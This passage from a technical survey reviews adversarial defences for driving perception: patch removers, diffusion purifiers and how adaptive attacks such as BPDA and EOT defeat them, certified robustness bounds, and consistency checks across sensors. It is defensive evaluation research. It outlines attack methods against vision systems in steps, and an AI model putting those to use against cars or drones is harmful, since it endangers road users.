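| INRIA, two | 38.7%, 0% | 83.7%, 0% | 81.6%, 1.0% |
| INRIA, triangular | 47.4%, 5.3% | 85.1%, 0% | 88.9%, 1.0% |
| INRIA, several objects | 47.5%, 0% | 76.4%, 0% | 78.5%, 1.0% |
| VOC, one | 54.0%, 2.9% | 46.2%, 1.2% | 56.3%, 2.4% |
| VOC, two | 53.8%, 1.3% | 38.7%, 1.2% | 46.7%, 2.4% |
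| VOC, triangular | 42.4%, 3.5% | 70.9%, 1.2% | 74.9%, 2.4% |
| VOC, several objects | 39.6%, 1.0% | 28.5%, 1.2% | 36.8%, 2.4% |

SaliSAM recovered more images than the rerun of Saliuitl in seven of the eight tests, but it also spoiled more clean ones. If the target recovery rate were 75%, SaliSAM would pass every INRIA test and fail every VOC test.

SaliSAM's average recovery rate was 84% on INRIA and 54% on VOC, but Saliuitl's original results average 48% on INRIA and 47% on VOC. The gap in SaliSAM's results is therefore not a general property of the two datasets, and it is weak evidence that patch removal works better for people than for a wider range of objects. The choice of images and the details of the attack seem to matter at least as much as the range of objects. Neither dataset shows the view from a car.

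A defence can also have a high recovery rate while reporting objects that aren't there. In the original single-patch INRIA test, ObjectSeeker, the certified defence in the AdROD comparison, had a higher recovery rate than Saliuitl (65% against 59%). But it retained only 60% of the clean mAP on the successfully attacked images, compared with 69% for Saliuitl, because it reported many duplicate and non-existent objects. On a road, some of these false detections could make the car brake.

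Mistakes on clean images need the same attention. At 10 images per second, a lost prediction rate of 2.4% would mean an error about every four seconds if the errors were evenly spread. SaliSAM runs its repair on every image, but its developers plan to add a detection step so that it doesn't have to. *False Positives Matter* argues that evaluations of patch removal generally overlook harmless areas that the defence mistakes for patches. A stop sign is also a compact, high-contrast pattern, and a defence that painted over it would hide it from the car, as an attack might.

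### Attacking through the purifier

An adaptive attack on a purifier targets the purifier and the perception network together. This can be difficult because some defences make gradients useless without making the network harder to fool, a problem called gradient masking.

For example, suppose a purifier rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. It turns both 100 and 101 into 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But it turns 108 into 112, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can still raise 100 to 108 and change the network's input by 16.

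Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how common this problem was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of the nine recent defences they examined depended on it, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of their methods, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces the missing gradient with an estimate. In its simplest form, the attacker:

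1. runs the image through the real purifier
2. calculates how the network's loss depends on the purified image
3. treats this as the gradient for the original image, as if the purifier had changed nothing
4. takes a PGD step and repeats

In the rounding example, BPDA ignores the flat steps and keeps pushing the value from 100 toward 108 until the rounded value changes.

Many purifiers also use random noise, so the gradient changes on every run. The attacker can average the gradients from several runs using expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that makes patches work from many viewpoints. If four runs give gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 0 for one pixel, the average is 1, so the attacker raises that pixel's value.

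Adaptive attacks are effective against simple cleaning. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested images of web pages that an AI agent had to read, not street scenes. An adaptive attack lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added noise.

BPDA is much less reliable against diffusion purifiers than against blurring or JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so the assumption in BPDA's third step is roughly true for them. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, so the estimated gradient can point in the wrong direction.

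The alternative is to calculate the exact gradient through every denoising step. *DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode over a long chain of steps, the memory needed to store the calculation, and the randomness of the denoising. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, solve the memory problem by saving only the image at each step and recalculating everything else, one step at a time, as the attack works backward through the chain. This takes longer but keeps the gradient exact.

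### VisionGuard and the hidden gradient

Standard diffusion purifiers denoise an image in a fixed sequence of many steps, adding fresh randomness along the way. VisionGuard, GuardAI's diffusion purifier, uses a deterministic method that can skip steps and needs as few as 30. A second version also uses a smaller network, which its developers trained to imitate the large network's noise predictions (a technique known as distillation) and then fine-tuned on clean images.

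The time per image on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX, a small onboard computer, fell sharply:

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 picture | Larger photograph of a face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | 4.7 s | 214 s |
| VisionGuard | 0.22 s | 7.6 s |
| VisionGuard, distilled | 0.14 s | 3.1 s |

Even the fastest version is too slow for driving at the larger size, since a car at 36 km/h would travel 31 metres while it processed one image. VisionGuard's main intended use is on drones, and its developers also tested it on aerial photographs:

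| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.1% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard diffusion | 71.2% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| VisionGuard | 70.9% | 60.2% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| Recovered share, VisionGuard | | 67% | 72% | 73% |

VisionGuard nearly matches the slower purifier, and its recovered shares are close to a 75% target. But single-step FGSM did more damage than PGD. If the budgets were the same, this should not happen in a proper white-box test, because PGD could always use the image that FGSM found. The difference is larger on CIFAR-10, where VisionGuard scored 68.5% under FGSM and 82.4% under PGD. The most likely explanation is that PGD was optimising against something other than the complete defended system, such as the classifier alone.

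Pikoulis and colleagues describe only one test as adaptive, an attack on photographs of faces using BPDA and EOT. VisionGuard clearly beat the standard purifier in this test. The distilled version kept 74.3% accuracy, which Savva and colleagues present as an improvement in robustness. Pikoulis and colleagues, however, attribute VisionGuard's advantage to a deterministic process that "effectively masks the gradient landscape" and so makes BPDA ineffective.

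This explanation is a warning sign because it accounts for the failure of one approximation but gives no reason to think that the harmful perturbations are gone. An attacker with the right gradient might still find them. Deterministic denoising should make an exact attack easier, because there is no randomness to average over and 30 steps need far less computation than hundreds. VisionGuard may be more robust than the standard purifier, but only an attack with exact gradients or a strong gradient-free attack can show this.

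### What happened to other diffusion purifiers

Researchers have already run such tests on DiffPure and similar defences. These are the accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10, before and after stronger evaluations:

| Defence | Stronger test by | Earlier result | Result of the stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, another diffusion purifier | Lee and Kim | 75.6% | 24.1% |
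| DISCO, a purifier without diffusion | Lee and Kim | 47.2% | 0% |
| DiffPure | *ADBM* | 71.3% | 45.8% |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 70.6% | 42.8% |

DiffPure's original evaluation used gradients computed with the adjoint method, which saves memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same total amount of noise, and computed gradients through the shorter process. *ADBM* (2024) built on their method and lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 45.8%. Du and colleagues used exact gradients.

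The lower figures would change whether DiffPure meets a recovery target. An undefended classifier of the type that Du and colleagues used scores about 94% on clean images and 0% under PGD, so with the lower figures, the share of lost accuracy that DiffPure recovers falls from about 75% to about 45%. In Pikoulis and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained classifier of the same design kept about 50% accuracy under several strong attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, so DiffPure no longer appears to have an advantage over adversarial training.

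Lee and Kim's results also show that high accuracy under BPDA is weak evidence of robustness. DiffPure scored 81.5% under BPDA, 35 points more than under Lee and Kim's own attack. AutoAttack, the usual standard for classifiers, also overstated DiffPure's robustness, leaving it at 63.6%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tested its purifier against adaptive attacks using 200 PGD steps with exact gradients, averaged over 20 random runs.

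In *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion purifier kept 69% accuracy when the researchers took gradients from a stand-in network. When they took gradients through the entire defence, accuracy averaged 28.1% on images that the system had initially classified correctly. The second attack took two days on two data-centre graphics processors to cover only 64 images. The computing time required helps explain why weak evaluations are so common, but a determined attacker could manage it.

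Researchers disagree about how to score a defence that gives random results. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, object to testing each attacked image only once, because an attacker can submit it again. If a purifier fails on 20% of runs, the chance of at least one failure in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Du and colleagues warn that stopping at the first failure can exaggerate an attack's success, so they average the network's outputs over 50 runs and count the result as one prediction. Both measures are useful for a car, because its camera sees the same patch or sign many times, and a single missed frame may be harmless or may come at a critical moment.

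Kassis and colleagues also question the idea behind diffusion purification, arguing that a gradient attack on the whole system mainly manipulates the diffusion model into producing a harmful image instead of a clean one. Their attack uses smooth, low-frequency changes that are hard for a denoiser to remove. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks instead of using the usual pixel budget, so this result is not directly comparable with those in the table. The result still shows that a purifier can have some robustness within one limit and none against a different kind of change.

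All these re-evaluations used image classifiers, so they do not measure how robust a purifier is in front of a driving network. They are still a good reason to repeat the driving tests with stronger attacks.

### Which defences faced an adaptive attack

The defences proposed for driving, or for detectors like those in cars, have received very different tests:

| Defence | Attacker's knowledge in the test |
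|---|---|
| LightPure | PGD against the segmentation network, without the purifier |
| VisionGuard | An approximate gradient through the purifier, on faces only |
| SaliSAM | No adaptive test reported |
| Saliuitl | Full knowledge of the step that detects attacks |
| AdROD | Full knowledge except for the random numbers |

LightPure's results therefore show that it can remove perturbations not designed to survive it. Its developers plan stronger white-box tests, which should take fairly little compute because LightPure is a short network and the steps they describe involve no randomness. The thresholding gives a zero gradient wherever it erases detail, so a careful test would also try BPDA and smooth perturbations.

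In a harder test of Saliuitl, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised patches both to hide people from the object detector and to avoid looking like an attack. As they gave more weight to the second goal, Saliuitl detected fewer patches and its recovery rate fell, but the patches also hid far fewer people. This suggests that the patches work partly because they produce strong activations. The evidence is limited to single patches on INRIA, and the researchers did not optimise the patches to survive the filling-in step. An attacker who targeted both detection and filling-in might do better.

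### Checks for a recovery claim

Before anyone counts a purifier's result toward a recovery target, it should pass these checks:

1. The attack targets the purifier and the perception network together, with exact gradients where possible. If researchers have to approximate, they should compare several approximations and report the lowest accuracy.
2. Stronger attacks do more damage. At the same budget, PGD should do at least as much harm as FGSM, and a white-box attack at least as much as a transferred one. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can turn the whole image grey, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. A defence that breaks any of these rules has probably faced a faulty attack.
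3. If the defence is random, researchers average the attack's gradients over many runs. They also report how often the defence fails on a single run and over a realistic series of camera images.
4. At least one attack violates the defence's assumptions. For LightPure, this could be a smooth perturbation, and for a patch remover, a patch that causes only weak activations.
5. The results come from driving scenes at the resolution that the car needs, and include any phantom objects. The target's limits on speed and lost clean accuracy apply to the same test.

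## Guarantees that hold for every attack within a limit

The accuracy figures for the defences so far come mostly from tests with particular attacks, and several fell when someone tried a stronger one. Such tests give only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. A certified defence gives a lower bound, through a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit, known or unknown, can change certain outputs. If a network labels 88% of the pixels correctly and the proof covers all of these, its accuracy within that limit cannot fall below 88%.

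Certified accuracy can be much lower than a network's accuracy under attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists, but only work for fairly small networks. The methods for large networks are conservative, so they may fail to certify an image even if no attack on it could succeed. Low certified accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network is easy to fool.

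### Randomized smoothing

The most common method for large networks takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. For a classifier, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each. The noise level σ is the noise's standard deviation, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Return the class that wins the most votes.
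4. From the vote counts, calculate a probability p that the winning class reaches or exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.
5. Convert p into a radius within which no attack can change the winner.

With two classes, the radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With a noise level of 0.25 and a probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The guarantee covers every attack whose ℓ2 length is less than the radius. The ℓ2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to colour values. With more than two classes, the formula still gives a valid radius if all the losing classes count as one.

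The guarantee works because an attack on the image shifts all the noisy copies by the same small amount. The shifted copies overlap heavily with the original ones, so the vote can change only gradually. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the boundary between the two classes lies at right angles to the shift. In the example, a shift of 0.16 could lower the winner's share from 90% to 74%, and a shift of 0.32 could lower it to 50%, a tie. The proof holds for any network design.

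The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all of 100 copies give the same answer, the p that this supports at 99.9% confidence is only 0.933, for a radius of 0.38. With 1,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 0.62. More noise increases the radius too, but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues found this trade-off on ImageNet:

| Radius | Noise level | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
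|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are tiny compared with the attacks in earlier sections. A colour Cityscapes image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels has 6,291,456 values. Changing each one by 8/255 gives a length of √6,291,456 × 8/255, or about 79, which is almost 250 times the radius of 0.32. Changing every value by only one step (1/255) still gives a length of 9.8. An attacker limited to 0.32 could change one value by about 82 steps, or about 6,700 values (0.1% of the total) by one step each. The proof does not cover larger changes, though the network may well resist them.

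### Guarantees for pixels

In segmentation, a guarantee for the whole image fails if even one pixel is unstable, such as one on the edge of a pedestrian. Certifying each pixel separately avoids this, but the risk of error accumulates. With about two million pixels and a 0.1% risk for each, as many as 2,000 certificates could be false.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) solved both problems with a method called SegCertify. The method labels a pixel only if the winning class has a probability above a threshold, such as 0.75, and abstains otherwise. At a noise level of 0.25, a threshold of 0.75 gives every labelled pixel a radius of 0.17. A statistical correction makes the test for each pixel stricter, which keeps the risk of any false certificate in the image below 0.1%.

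They tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images. An ordinary network at full scale had a pixel accuracy of 97% and an mIoU of 0.81, and took half a second per image. In some of the runs below, the researchers shrank the image before segmentation and enlarged the result afterwards:

| Image scale | Radius | Certified pixel accuracy | mIoU | Pixels without a label | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
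| Full | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 s |
| Full | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 s |
| Half | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 s |
| Quarter | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% | 230 s |

At the smallest radius, the network is certain to retain 91% of the ordinary network's pixel accuracy. Shrinking the image allows a larger radius because it averages out some of the noise, but it also removes detail, and the ordinary network's mIoU is only 0.60 at quarter scale. An attack could lower mIoU below the values in the mIoU column by causing wrong labels on pixels where the network had abstained.

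A car cannot wait 93 seconds for each image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the noisy copies by limiting how fast the network's output can change. They constrain every layer so that a change of length 1 in the image changes the output by at most a known amount L, called the Lipschitz constant. A pixel's label is then safe up to a radius of:

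(highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (√2 × L)

If L is 1 and "pedestrian" leads "road" by 0.17, the radius is 0.12. Since one perturbation has to change the labels of all the targeted pixels, the attacker must divide the budget among them. Suppose the three weakest pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, and the budget is 0.10. The attacker could change any one label alone, but could change several together only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than 0.10². The first two use up the whole budget (0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01), so at most two labels can change.

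On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the certified pixel accuracies were:

| Radius | Lipschitz network, about 0.1 s per image | SegCertify, about 60 s per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.8% | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | 77.3% | 84.8% |

The Lipschitz guarantee is also certain, while a smoothing guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing still gives better accuracy when there is enough time to process many copies. Their method also cannot be used with standard transformers, because ordinary attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

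The same calculation can cover a single class, which would matter for pedestrians. The researchers tried this on medical images, using a network that finds polyps. At a radius of 0.1, they could guarantee only that an attack would hide at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

Others are trying to make smoothing itself faster. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, which replaces thousands of runs with one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes smoothing almost ten times faster. Both papers studied classifiers, and even with a tenfold speedup, SegCertify would still take about nine seconds per image.

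### Guarantees for boxes and distances

A detector's output includes coordinates, and a vote between classes does not work for these. Averaging them over the noisy copies is possible, but a few extreme values can distort the result. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. If an attack has a length of at most ε, the median under attack must stay between two percentiles of the values without the attack:

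Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

With their settings, ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a pedestrian's box is at pixel 100 in the median copy, 96 at the lower percentile and 105 at the upper one. No attack within the limit can then move the edge outside that range. In practice the range is slightly wider, to allow for sampling error. The method repeats this for all four edges, finds the worst possible box, and certifies the detection if this box still has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one.

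The detector may list its boxes in a different order on each copy, so the software must first match them. It groups the boxes by class and position, then sorts each group. A pedestrian who is detected in only some copies can still disrupt the matching.

Smoothing lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 on clean COCO images from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the certified average precision was only 4.2%. Each image needed 2,000 runs of the detector. An attack within the same limit reduced the smoothed detector's recall by just 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certificate probably greatly understates the detector's robustness. But the attack used only 20 steps and five noise samples per gradient, so a stronger one might have reduced recall further.

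Progress since then has been slow. *LipSSD* (2026) applies Lipschitz constraints to a detector but doesn't certify its output. It attributes the difficulty of certifying detectors to the varying number of boxes and to the thresholding and non-maximum suppression that follow.

Median smoothing could in principle also certify depth estimates, because it works for any numerical output. If the two percentiles for a pedestrian's distance were 9 and 12 metres, no attack within the limit could make the pedestrian appear more than 12 metres away. A depth target needs this kind of bound, but Chiang and colleagues tested the method only on detectors.

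### Guarantees against patches

A printed patch changes its pixels far more than any of these radii allow, so a guarantee against patches needs a different proof. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker can't influence the rest of the image. The patch's location is unknown, so the defence tries many masks.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. It blanks out each side of each line in turn and runs the detector on what remains, which gives 120 masked images in addition to the original. If the patch is on a litter bin to the left of a pedestrian, blanking out the left side of a vertical line between them removes the patch and leaves the pedestrian whole. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, blanking out everything above a horizontal line just below it leaves only the legs, which may be enough for a detection.

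The software then has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker exploit this step. It deletes a box found in a masked image only if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose the pedestrian's true box is 40 by 100 pixels, and the detector finds the lower half, 40 by 50. To get this box deleted, an attacker would have to create a false "pedestrian" box that covers more than 60% of it, and therefore more than 30% of the true box, so a box labelled "pedestrian" always remains in the right place.

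To certify an object, the researchers check every possible position of a patch of a given size. Certified recall is the fraction of objects for which the proof succeeds at all of them. These are the results on KITTI for a square patch covering 1% of the image, with the detectors set to find 80% of the objects on clean images:

| Position of the patch | YOLOR | Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone |
|---|---|---|
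| Anywhere on the object | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% | 43.7% |
| Far from the object | 82.3% | 68.8% |

ObjectSeeker reduced YOLOR's average precision on clean images only slightly, from 93.2% to 92.9%. However, its guarantee covers only about one object in ten when the patch is on the object, which is the obvious place to put a patch meant to hide it. Part of the reason is the patch's size. In an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the area is about 145 pixels wide, large enough to cover a distant pedestrian completely.

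Certified recall is also easier to achieve than ordinary recall, because any overlap with the object counts. This is why YOLOR could score 82.3% even though it finds only 80% of objects by the usual standard. A box covering the whole street would also count, but it would be useless to a planner. For patches far from the object, a stricter version requires an IoU of at least 0.5. With YOLOR on VOC, it certified 48% of objects, compared with 59% under the easier criterion.

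Running time depends mostly on the number of lines and graphics processors. With 10 lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds per VOC image on one processor and 117 on eight. Halving the image's side length reduced the time on eight processors to 40 milliseconds. That is fast enough for driving, but few cars could spare eight graphics processors for one camera. The KITTI results above used 30 lines in each direction, which need about three times as many detector runs as 10.

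Masking is a problem for segmentation because the network must also label the hidden pixels. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) therefore fill in the hidden areas with an image-completion network before segmentation. Their method, demasked smoothing, has two modes.

In recovery mode, the software divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest expected patch. It makes five versions of the image, each showing a different fifth of the strips, and fills in the rest. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it can affect at most two versions. The software then segments each version and gives each pixel its most common label. If all five versions agree on a pixel's label in the clean image, at least three still agree under attack, so the label cannot change.

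Detection mode only has to reveal an attack. Each version now hides a single strip, and the strips overlap so that one of them always covers the whole patch. If every version's segmentation matches the original segmentation at a pixel, the patch cannot have changed that pixel's label. Otherwise the system raises an alert.

On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes, the results with the BEiT-B transformer were:

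| | Recovery, 0.5% patch | Detection, 1% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mIoU, originally 53.1% | 24.9% | 53.1% |
| Pixels certified and correct | 46.2% | 63.6% |
| Certified mean recall | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Correct pixels with a false alert | none | 20.0% |
| Average time per image, on five graphics processors | 2.2 s | 3.6 s |

Recovery mode more than halves the mIoU on clean images, a large loss to accept for protection against a patch that may never appear. Detection mode leaves the segmentation unchanged, but false alerts on a fifth of the correct pixels would leave the planner with uncertain labels for much of the street. Certified mean recall gives every class equal weight, so its low value shows that the guarantee mostly covers large areas such as road and sky. Yatsura and colleagues do not report a certified mIoU because an attack could assign any class to the uncertified pixels, which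 would make the lower bound meaningless.

Several newer patch guarantees cover image labels, so they don't replace these results for boxes and pixels. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies lists of the object types in an image by treating each type as a separate yes-or-no question. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified attack detection to images that the network misclassifies or labels differently under different masks.

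### What the guarantees leave out

A proof covers only changes within its limit, and many real changes are outside it. Brightening a Cityscapes image by one step exceeds every certified radius above. A change of viewpoint is much larger still, because it moves whole objects across the image. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

One answer is to apply randomized smoothing to the change itself. Fischer and colleagues point out that SegCertify can use random rotations instead of random noise, which makes the certified radius an angle. They tried this on 3D models of objects and reached 69% accuracy with a guarantee against rotation. A similar method could work for brightness, since a single number describes it. A moving car is harder because new surfaces come into view that rotating an existing image cannot reproduce.

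Patch guarantees handle changes in lighting and viewpoint better, at least for the patch itself. The proof allows any pixel values inside the patch, so it still holds when sunlight or a printer changes the colours. Xiang and colleagues consider their guarantee too conservative for this reason, and suggest that modelling what an attacker can print might strengthen it. The limit on size is more of a problem, because a patch fills more of the image as the car approaches and may exceed the size the guarantee covers.

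Defending against several patches at once requires more masks. In a small test with two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker combined its masks in pairs. Certified recall on VOC was 52% for patches far from the object and 5% for patches on it. The test covered only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions, because a typical image has more than 100 billion, so these figures are estimates rather than full guarantees.

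ObjectSeeker's guarantee is also limited to attacks that hide objects. A poster that causes the detector to report a nonexistent vehicle could still make the car brake, and the masked images give the detector more chances to make such errors. Xiang and colleagues suggest running a classifier on every box and removing any box where the classifier and detector labels disagree, but this check would come without a proof.

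## Checking the camera against other sensors, tasks and frames

ObjectSeeker suggests checking a detector's boxes with a separate classifier. Other outputs can also serve as checks, because an attack usually targets a single output, which then contradicts those the attack did not change. Suppose an attack removes a pedestrian 10 metres ahead from the detector's list. The segmentation network may still label the pedestrian's pixels, a lidar may still receive reflections from the same place, and the detector itself found a pedestrian there a thirtieth of a second earlier. Software that compares these outputs can find the contradiction without knowing what kind of attack caused it.

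Detecting an attack is easier than correcting the output. An alarm lets the car slow down or rely on another sensor, but a pedestrian hidden by the attack is still missing from the list of detected objects, so no accuracy is recovered. To recover it, the system must also identify which of the conflicting outputs is wrong and have a correct one to replace it.

### Comparing two tasks on one image

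Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, compared edges. A pedestrian's outline should appear in the same place in the camera image, as a change in colour, in the depth map, as a jump in distance, and in the segmentation, as a boundary between two labels. Their network estimates depth and segmentation together, and the check then takes four steps:

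1. Extract the edges from the image, the depth map and the segmentation.
2. Compare each of the three pairs using structural similarity, a score that compares small patches and equals 1 if they are identical.
3. Flag every pair whose score is below a threshold.
4. Raise an alarm if at least two of the three pairs have a flag.

The edges never match perfectly, partly because shadows and textures create edges in the image that the other two should not contain. On clean KITTI images, the average similarity was between 0.21 and 0.44. Klingner and colleagues therefore set the thresholds on clean images, allowing false alarms on 5% of them. The table shows the percentage of disturbed images that the check detected. Strength is the root mean square change to a colour value, apparently in steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

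| Disturbance | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, KITTI | 6% | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| Random noise, KITTI | 6% | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| PGD, Cityscapes | 10% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise, Cityscapes | 11% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The check detected up to 100% of strong attacks, but at strength 1 on KITTI it flagged only 6% of attacked images, compared with 5% of clean ones. Klingner and colleagues consider attacks of strength 8 and above reliably detected, although the check missed 29% of the PGD attacks at that strength on KITTI. They suggest using more robust training against weaker attacks. Random noise triggered the check at least as often as PGD did, so an alarm means the outputs are unreliable, whether or not anyone is attacking the car.

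A false alarm rate of 5% is useful for comparing methods but far too high for a car. At 30 frames a second, it means 1.5 false alarms every second, or 5,400 an hour. The car could wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur every four to five minutes, but consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so false alarms would tend to cluster, making runs of three more common. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 108,000 frames. The tests used 200 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images, too few to measure such a low rate.

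The edge check scores the whole image at once, so it may overlook an attack on a small area. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) point out this weakness and compare individual objects instead. They run an object detector alongside an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object separately. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes with a match and the share of outlines with a match.

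Suppose the detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation network finds 8, and 6 of them match. The matched fraction is 0.60 for the detector and 0.75 for the segmentation network, so the score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. If an attack adds 30 phantom boxes to the detector's output, its fraction drops to 6/40 = 0.15 and the score drops to 0.25.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 BDD100K images, attacking one network at a time with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best. AUC here is the probability that an attacked image scores lower than a clean one.

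The pairs that detected attacks best were networks with similar designs, even though attacks transfer easily between them. An attack on a Faster R-CNN detector lowered its mAP from 30.2% to 0.18%. It also lowered the mAP of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network with the same backbone, from 19.8% to 1.5%. The two networks made different mistakes, so comparing their outputs reliably reveals the attack but leaves no correct output to use. Under the same attack, Mask2Former, a segmentation network with a transformer backbone, kept an mAP of 9.4%, compared with 21.0% on clean images. A project that has to recover accuracy may therefore do better with dissimilar networks, even if they detect attacks less reliably.

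Confusing detection with recovery can also distort comparisons between defences. Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.9% for their consistency check and 19% for RobustDet, a detector designed to withstand attacks. RobustDet's 19% is the share of attacked images on which its output still agreed well enough with the human labels. Its mAP under attack was 6.2%, a recovered share of 20%, although its clean mAP was only 19.8%. The consistency check leaves the attacked detector's mAP at 0.18%, so it recovers nothing.

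Chen and colleagues also drove a test vehicle towards a printed adversarial stop sign. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, while the segmentation network still found it. The software recorded the alarm but did not pass it to the driving functions.

### Falling back on another sensor

Another sensor can help to replace a wrong value as well as reveal it. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, tried this on a small indoor test car with a depth camera and a lidar. A general forecasting model predicts the distance to an obstacle from recent readings, and a small network uses the forecast to correct the camera's current reading. The software then compares the uncorrected camera reading with the lidar's to decide how much of the correction to apply:

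output = (1 − w) × camera distance + w × corrected distance

The weight w is 0 if the two sensors differ by less than a lower threshold and 1 if they differ by more than an upper threshold. For example, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 metres, a camera reading of 3.0 metres and a lidar reading of 2.5 metres could give a weight of 0.75. If the corrected distance is 2.6 metres, the output is 0.25 × 3.0 + 0.75 × 2.6 = 2.7 metres.

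The lidar's reading never directly replaces the camera's, because the lidar on this car was too inaccurate. The car's motion matters during training, when the network learns that the distance to an obstacle should shrink by the car's speed multiplied by the time. These are the root mean square errors after the researchers added artificial errors and gaps to recorded camera distances:

| Method | Weak disturbance | Medium | Strong |
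|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.11 m | 0.19 m | 0.32 m |
| Forecast alone | 0.23 m | 0.36 m | 0.50 m |
| Kalman filter | | | 0.45 m |
| Lidar alone | | | 0.60 m |

Tsai and colleagues' main result is that the correction's error is up to 35% lower than that of the forecasting methods. They do not report the error of the uncorrected camera signal, so the share of lost accuracy that the correction recovers is unknown.

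In the stop-sign trials, the car stopped in time in all 30 approaches without an attack, in 5 of 30 with an adversarial patch over the sign, and in 24 of 30 with the patch and the correction. The system therefore recovered 19 of the 25 lost stops, or 76%. The attack was crude, though, since patches covering 30% or 60% of the sign never prevented a stop and only those covering at least 90% did. The trials mainly show that the system can bridge a short gap after the sign disappears from view. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the gap lasted three seconds.

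An infrared camera can back up an ordinary one. Savva and colleagues ran one detector on each type of image in DroneVehicle, an aerial dataset. Where two boxes overlapped with an IoU above 0.5, the infrared result replaced the ordinary one.

| | Clean mAP | mAP with random noise | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
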